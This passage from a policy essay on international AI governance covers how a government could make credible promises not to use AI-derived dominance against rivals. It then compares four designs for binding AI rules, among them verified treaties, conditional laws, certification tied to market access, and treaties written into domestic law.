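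The promise faces an extreme form of the commitment problem. One difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that matters today, such as a damaged reputation, may look trivial to a government that AI has made far stronger than all others. It is also unclear whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain. The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A rival may trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change either of them.

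The United States could respond with costly signals, actions that a government with aggressive plans would not find worth imitating. It could also try to make trampling difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Their ideas include changing war powers and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of AI models. They accept that if the United States were certain to be the only country to gain decisive new capabilities, a credible promise would be hard to make and might require technical breakthroughs.

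Real rivals are less certain, which makes the task easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would attack if it saw more than a 5% chance of being dominated. It thinks there is a 40% chance that AI can give one country the power to dominate others, a 50% chance that America would get that power first, and a 40% chance that America would then use it. Multiplied together, these give an 8% chance. America could lower this to 4% by halving the last estimate to 20%. If the rival were sure of the first two points, America would have to reduce the last estimate to below 5%, which is much harder.

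Companies also affect the credibility of a government's promises. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A promise from the American government may therefore persuade few people in Beijing if it doesn't restrict American laboratories.

### Four designs for agreement

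The next table compares four ways for a government to tie its AI rules to those of other countries.

| Design | Does it bind the home government? | Does it bind foreign governments? | How could a new government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified treaty | Yes, mainly because others would respond to a breach | Yes, if they join | Withdraw after giving notice, or neglect inspections |
| Law that takes effect only if rivals adopt one | Only after rivals act, and until repeal | No, but it rewards them for acting | Repeal it, or declare that the rivals' laws don't qualify |
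| Market access tied to certification | Weakly, unless domestic firms need the same certificate | No, but it puts pressure on those whose firms want access | Grant waivers, or accept lax certificates |
| Treaty written into domestic law | Yes, through its own courts as well as its partners | Yes under the treaty, and more firmly if they also write it into law | Repeal the law and withdraw from the treaty |

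A verified treaty deals with the spillover directly, but its weakness is that states can withdraw. In 2019 the United States left a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles after accusing Russia of breaking it, and the treaty required only six months' notice. More than one generation of AI models can come out in six months, so the same notice might protect the other parties better in an AI treaty than it did in the missile treaty, provided that inspections continue until the withdrawal takes effect.

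A conditional law protects a country from being the only one to restrain itself, which left it worse off in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If each country's law takes effect only after the other's does, neither ever will, so each should take effect once the other has been passed. The condition also has to be precise. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the EU offered to raise its emissions target from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never made the increase, and the word "comparable" left it plenty of room to decide whether the condition had been met. Companies also have little reason to prepare for a law that may never take effect.

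The United States uses access to its aviation market to support international safety standards. Its regulators assess whether other countries supervise their airlines to those standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in 2023. An international body would certify countries, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones. Domestic companies that had paid for certification would want to keep the import rule, giving it defenders that most AI safety rules lack. But the threat of lost trade doesn't work against systems that a laboratory uses only internally or a military never sells, and China and the United States can each do without much of the other's AI market.

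A treaty written into domestic law comes closest to addressing both problems, because companies, courts and foreign partners can all object when a government breaks its commitment. How strongly it binds depends on the constitution. In the EU, a treaty the Union has concluded takes precedence over ordinary legislation. If such a treaty had fixed the start date for the rules on high-risk systems, lawmakers couldn't have lawfully postponed it on their own. In the United States, Congress can override a treaty domestically with a later statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress.

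Congress can try to make it harder for a president to withdraw from a treaty. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without either an act of Congress or the support of two-thirds of the Senate, though no court has ruled on that law. A similar clause in an AI statute would require a president to win a vote before leaving an AI treaty. It would be less effective against a president who stayed in the treaty but stopped funding inspectors.
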